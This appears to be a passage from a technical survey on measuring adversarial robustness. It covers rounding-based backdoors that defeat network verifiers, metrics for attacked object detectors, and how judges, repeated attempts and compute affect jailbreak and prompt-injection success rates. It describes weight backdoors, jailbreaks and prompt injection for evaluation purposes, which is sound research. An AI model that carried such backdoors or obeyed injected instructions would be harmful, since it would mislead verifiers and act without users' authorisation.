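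The researchers then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, two components of α,β-CROWN. None of the eight reliably detected the precision backdoor, and all failed on the hardest of three backdoors based on order. That backdoor did not activate in any of the environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still allow for it because the order in a real system is hard to predict.

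An attacker who controls the weights built these networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also tested ordinary networks, using the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had verified. Rounding produced false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only at ℓ2 limits between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual limits, a search found no valid image that disproved a test image's certificate.

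Murray then altered the networks by adding a large constant (one million for MNIST) to every unit of the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. Single-precision numbers of that size are about 0.06 apart, so the calculation loses small differences between logits. The alteration makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, and the certifier's results barely changed.

| Altered network | Constant added | Certified images that the search refuted |
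|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 of 9,549 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 million | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 (7.9%) |

The MNIST network's test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. The failure counts are minimums because the search could have missed some.

Rounding is a small concern at the standard perturbation limits for an evaluator who trained the network, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic is not enough when the network comes from an untrusted source.

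### Proofs that account for rounding

Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the perturbation set and requires a margin that also covers this movement. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and took only milliseconds per image. It lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. The Rocq proof assistant has checked the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. The method covers only fully connected networks so far.

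Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds can also be sound for a deployed network if it always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. This is practical on a fixed device but difficult on a GPU, where the order can vary between runs.

A third approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems of this kind. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly. They aren't ready to replace network verifiers, because they left most problems unanswered and more than a fifth of the answers they gave were wrong.

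Rounding affects counterexamples too. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues checked submitted counterexamples by recalculating the outputs from the inputs, rather than using the outputs that the tools reported. According to Ladner and colleagues, an input very close to the decision boundary can still count as a counterexample in one computing environment and not in another. Earlier competitions had tolerated small violations of the limits, so one tool could get credit for a proof and another for a counterexample to the same property.

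In 2026 the organisers fixed the software versions and required every input to stay exactly within its limits. If the recalculated output meets the failure condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. An evaluator can be similarly cautious by rerunning each adversarial example on the deployed system and treating margins close to zero as undecided.

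### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the claim that the evaluator has to support, and on the access and model size available.

| Question | Access needed | Model size | Method | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider make this service fail? | Scores or labels | Any | Square Attack or a label-only attack | Each success proves a failure; the remaining accuracy is an upper bound |
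| How does this model compare with published ones? | Weights and gradients | Any that the evaluator can run | AutoAttack, plus an adaptive attack for unusual defences | A comparable upper bound |
| Is this image safe from every change within ε? | Weights | Up to a few million parameters, preferably with certified training | α,β-CROWN | A proof for the analysed network, a counterexample or no answer |
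| Can the system certify each input as it arrives? | Control over design and training | Depends on the architecture | A Lipschitz network | A certificate from one run, often with lower clean accuracy |
| Can a large model have any guarantee? | Labels from thousands of runs per image, and control over deployment | Any | Randomised smoothing | A statistical ℓ2 guarantee for the vote |
| Do the proofs hold on the deployed system? | The deployed system, with gradients if possible | Any | Attacks on the "proved" images, with the real hardware, precision and batch size | A success refutes a proof; failures can't confirm one |

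## Object detectors, text classifiers and language models

An image classifier gives one label per image, so each answer is either right or wrong. An object detector returns a list of boxes and a language model returns free text, so the evaluator first has to decide what counts as a failure. When the input is text, the evaluator also needs a replacement for ε, because words are discrete and can't be shifted by a small amount such as 8/255, as pixel values can.

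### Object detectors: missed and invented objects

An object detector marks each object it finds with a box, a class and a confidence score. The evaluator compares the detector's boxes with the true ones by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

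To compute average precision (AP) for one class, the evaluator sorts the boxes from most to least confident. At each correct box, the evaluator notes the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. In its simplest form, AP is the sum of these shares divided by the number of real objects, so a missed object adds nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all classes and often over several IoU thresholds. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses mAP as its only measure of attack performance on digital images.

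Very different failures can produce the same score. Suppose four images contain one car each, and the detector finds all four without a false alarm. One attack then makes the detector miss two cars, while another makes it report four cars that don't exist but miss none of the real ones.

| | Boxes, most confident first | AP | Cars missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | right, right, right, right | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
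| Hides two cars | right, right | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Invents four cars | wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, right | 0.5 | 0% | 1 |

A driverless car might hit an object that its detector misses, or brake for one that isn't there. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar images, reports missed objects and false alarms alongside mAP. Under its attack, the detector missed 41% of the objects and produced about one false alarm per image. The documentation of the HEART library recommends separate measures for invented, missed and misclassified objects.

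A misplaced box can count as two errors. If an attack shifts a perfectly placed, 100-pixel-wide box sideways by 40 pixels, its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box falls to 60/140, or 0.43. At a threshold of 0.5, the evaluator records both a missed object and a false alarm.

Some attacks only aim to hide objects. *ARMOR* (2026), which defends detectors against patterned patches that hide cars in aerial images, measures the detector's average confidence in the real objects. This measure shows directly whether a patch works, but it ignores false alarms, so the main results also include average precision (AP).

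The usual pixel limits still apply to detectors. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) runs FGSM and PGD at 8/255 on everyday photographs and plots mAP against the number of attack steps. But AP depends on the ranking of all the boxes in the test set, so the evaluator can't mark each image as robust or not and then combine attacks image by image.

Proving a detector robust requires a yes-or-no property for each image. Ladner and colleagues describe one for a small version of the YOLO detector, which proposes 845 boxes per image. The property holds if at least one box still finds the object with enough confidence after any allowed change to the image. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved it in 66 of 72 cases and left the other six undecided. The property does not cover false detections, so a detector could satisfy it and still report many objects that aren't there.

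### Text classifiers: word lists and boxes

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, still gives each input one label, so the definition of accuracy stays the same and only the perturbation set changes. One option is to list allowed substitutions for each word, such as synonyms and common misspellings. If each word of a ten-word sentence has five allowed replacements, the set contains 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sentences. Every adversarial example is a real piece of text that a person can read. But substitutions that are harmless individually can change the meaning when combined, and the set leaves out sentences that express the same idea with a different structure.

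To include rephrasings, researchers work with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from sentences. Sentences with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. A small network then classifies the embedding. As in the image test, an evaluator could try to prove that the classification stays the same for every embedding within ε of the original. *ANTONIO* (2023), a method for building such tests, calls this kind of proof mathematically sound but useless in practice. A small region around one embedding may contain no other sentence, and then the proof adds nothing to an ordinary accuracy test.

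*ANTONIO* instead draws a box around the embeddings of known variants of a sentence, using the lowest and highest values in each dimension. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and three variants were at (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.7). The box would run from 0.1 to 0.4 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 0.7 in the second. It would include the corner (0.4, 0.2), which is far from all three variants and may not be the embedding of any sentence.

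The safeNLP benchmark, part of the verification competition, contains 1,080 such boxes, each with 30 dimensions. Its developers made the variants by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase whole sentences. The benchmark uses two classifiers, each with a single hidden layer of 128 units. One recognises people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other recognises medical queries. The verifier has 20 seconds per box to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere inside it.

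α,β-CROWN settled every case, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found all 662 counterexamples, using PGD. PGD works well here because embeddings, like pixels, can change by small amounts.

On safeNLP, a proof is more informative than a counterexample, while the reverse is true for images. A proof covers all the variants used to build the box, although a new rephrasing could fall outside it. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The classifiers failed on 61% of the boxes, but this doesn't mean that 61% of the sentences have a rephrasing that fools them. To show that, an evaluator would have to find those rephrasings.

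### Language models: no agreed ε

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an attack that gets around this training. Rando and colleagues explain why researchers have no agreed limit on how much such an attack may change the input. An image test needs a limit because the right answer depends on the input, and replacing a photo of a cat with one of a dog isn't an attack. But a model should never give instructions for making a weapon, whatever the prompt, so there is no original input to measure changes from.

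Researchers therefore usually let the attacker write anything, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. This makes it unclear what should count as an attack. For example, someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output but learns nothing new.

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. An evaluator can cap image changes at 8/255 and run PGD on the pixels, but has no such limit for the text. If the model answers in free text, the evaluator also needs a way to decide which answers are failures.

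### Why searching over tokens is weaker

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker has to replace whole tokens, whereas PGD can change every pixel of an image slightly. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a token, so it may not predict the effect of a replacement whose numbers are very different. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are 2 million possible single replacements and 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations.

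*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used attack that uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements, then runs the model on 128 of them and keeps the best. One step therefore takes over a hundred forward passes, while a PGD step on an image takes one forward and one backward pass.

Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as close to random, and note that human experts still find stronger attacks than programs do. The AI agents in *Claudini* have since improved on existing automated attacks, so that gap may be closing. For now, a failed automated attack on a language model is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on an ordinary image classifier. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a study in which attacks adapted to 12 recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the success rates reported from the original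 tests were near zero.

### How judges change the score

Checking whether an image classifier gave the wrong label is easy, but deciding whether a language model's response is harmful takes judgment, and researchers usually leave this to a program. The simplest programs search for phrases typical of refusals. Others are classifiers trained on harmful text, or language models that follow written criteria.

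Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two older Llama models. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
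| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews. OpenAI Moderation mostly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. The first difference between the models could be due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons, but the second is statistically significant. The human labels come from one person, so they are a reference point that may contain errors.

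The success rate also depends on the cutoff for harm. With one judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors:

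measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where t is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their example, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. These figures correspond to t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first system, and t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 for the second.

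A judge's false alarms matter most when few attacks really succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge detects 90% of the successes but also flags 5% of the failures, the measured success rate is 5.9% and most of the recorded successes are errors. A poor judge can therefore make a language model look either more or less robust than it is, whereas a weak attack on an image model can only make the model look too robust.

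### How the number of attempts changes the score

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker can repeat a failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The calculation changes if some requests are harder than others. In the last column of the table, attempts are assumed to succeed 10% of the time on half of the requests and never on the rest, so the average is still 5%.

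| Attempts | 5% on every request | 10% on half, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

A single-attempt success rate is therefore not enough to predict the result of many attempts. An evaluator has to run those attempts, or at least estimate the success rate separately for each request.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that did not account for the number of attempts. One attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%, but the first figure came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second came from a single response. With 392 responses, even a 1% chance per response would give a 98% chance of at least one success.

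They also tested an older Llama 2 model without any attack, by sending each of 160 requests 50 times with a setting that makes the output very random. The judge recorded at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, with a different judge. Some of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, so the 83% overstates the danger, but a new attack should still have to do better than simply repeating the request.

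Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it will record at least one false success for 39% of requests after 50 attempts. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and the judge's error rate along with the success rate.

### Model size and the cost of an attack

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that evaluators should also count an attacker's computation, since one attempt can require far more than another. They tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model with up to ten queries per request. The table compares the gradient-guided attack with one that needs little computation because it rewrites requests using fixed templates. Computation is measured in trillions of arithmetic operations.

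| Parameters | Success, gradient-guided | Success, templates | Computation for 50% success, gradient-guided | Computation for 50% success, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 20 | 8 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 98% | 174 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 94% | 400 | 23 |

The largest model resisted the gradient-guided attack better, but the templates still worked on nearly every request. The gradient-guided attack's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, which is better evidence of added robustness than the twentyfold rise in the compute it needed. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step of the attack takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to fool.

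Extra safety training also helped against some attacks and not others. In a version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with such training, the success rate of template attacks fell slightly, from 86% to 83%, but that of the gradient-guided attack rose from 36% to 67%.

Other results from 2026 differ on whether larger models are more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score the quality of text, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences worked better on larger models. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, some of which had false labels. Robustness to the false labels generally grew with model capacity, although a 3-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a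 7-billion-parameter one. These results don't contradict each other, because resisting false examples is a different ability from refusing harmful requests. They do mean that a larger model needs its own test for each kind of attack.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that problems in this field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Harm is partly subjective, and attackers have no agreed limits. Without a precise property to prove, developers have little hope of building defences with guarantees. Companies often change their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test. Evaluators also have to measure usefulness, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade could pass without meaningful progress, since a decade of work hasn't solved even the problem of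 perturbed pixels.

They also consider the reply that newer models are harder to attack. They accept this may be true on average, but point out that most models still produce harmful output under some attack. Another reply is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never reveal.

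A third reply is that researchers have deliberately moved from artificial problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues agree that showing a real vulnerability is useful even when nobody can measure it precisely. But for scientific progress, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, like the image problems defined by limits on pixel changes.

Some attacks on language models can be scored without judging whether the output is harmful. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make it take an unauthorised action. If the goal is to make the agent send an email, a program can check whether it did. But the attacker can write anything, so a low success rate is only as reliable as the evaluator's search for effective attacks.
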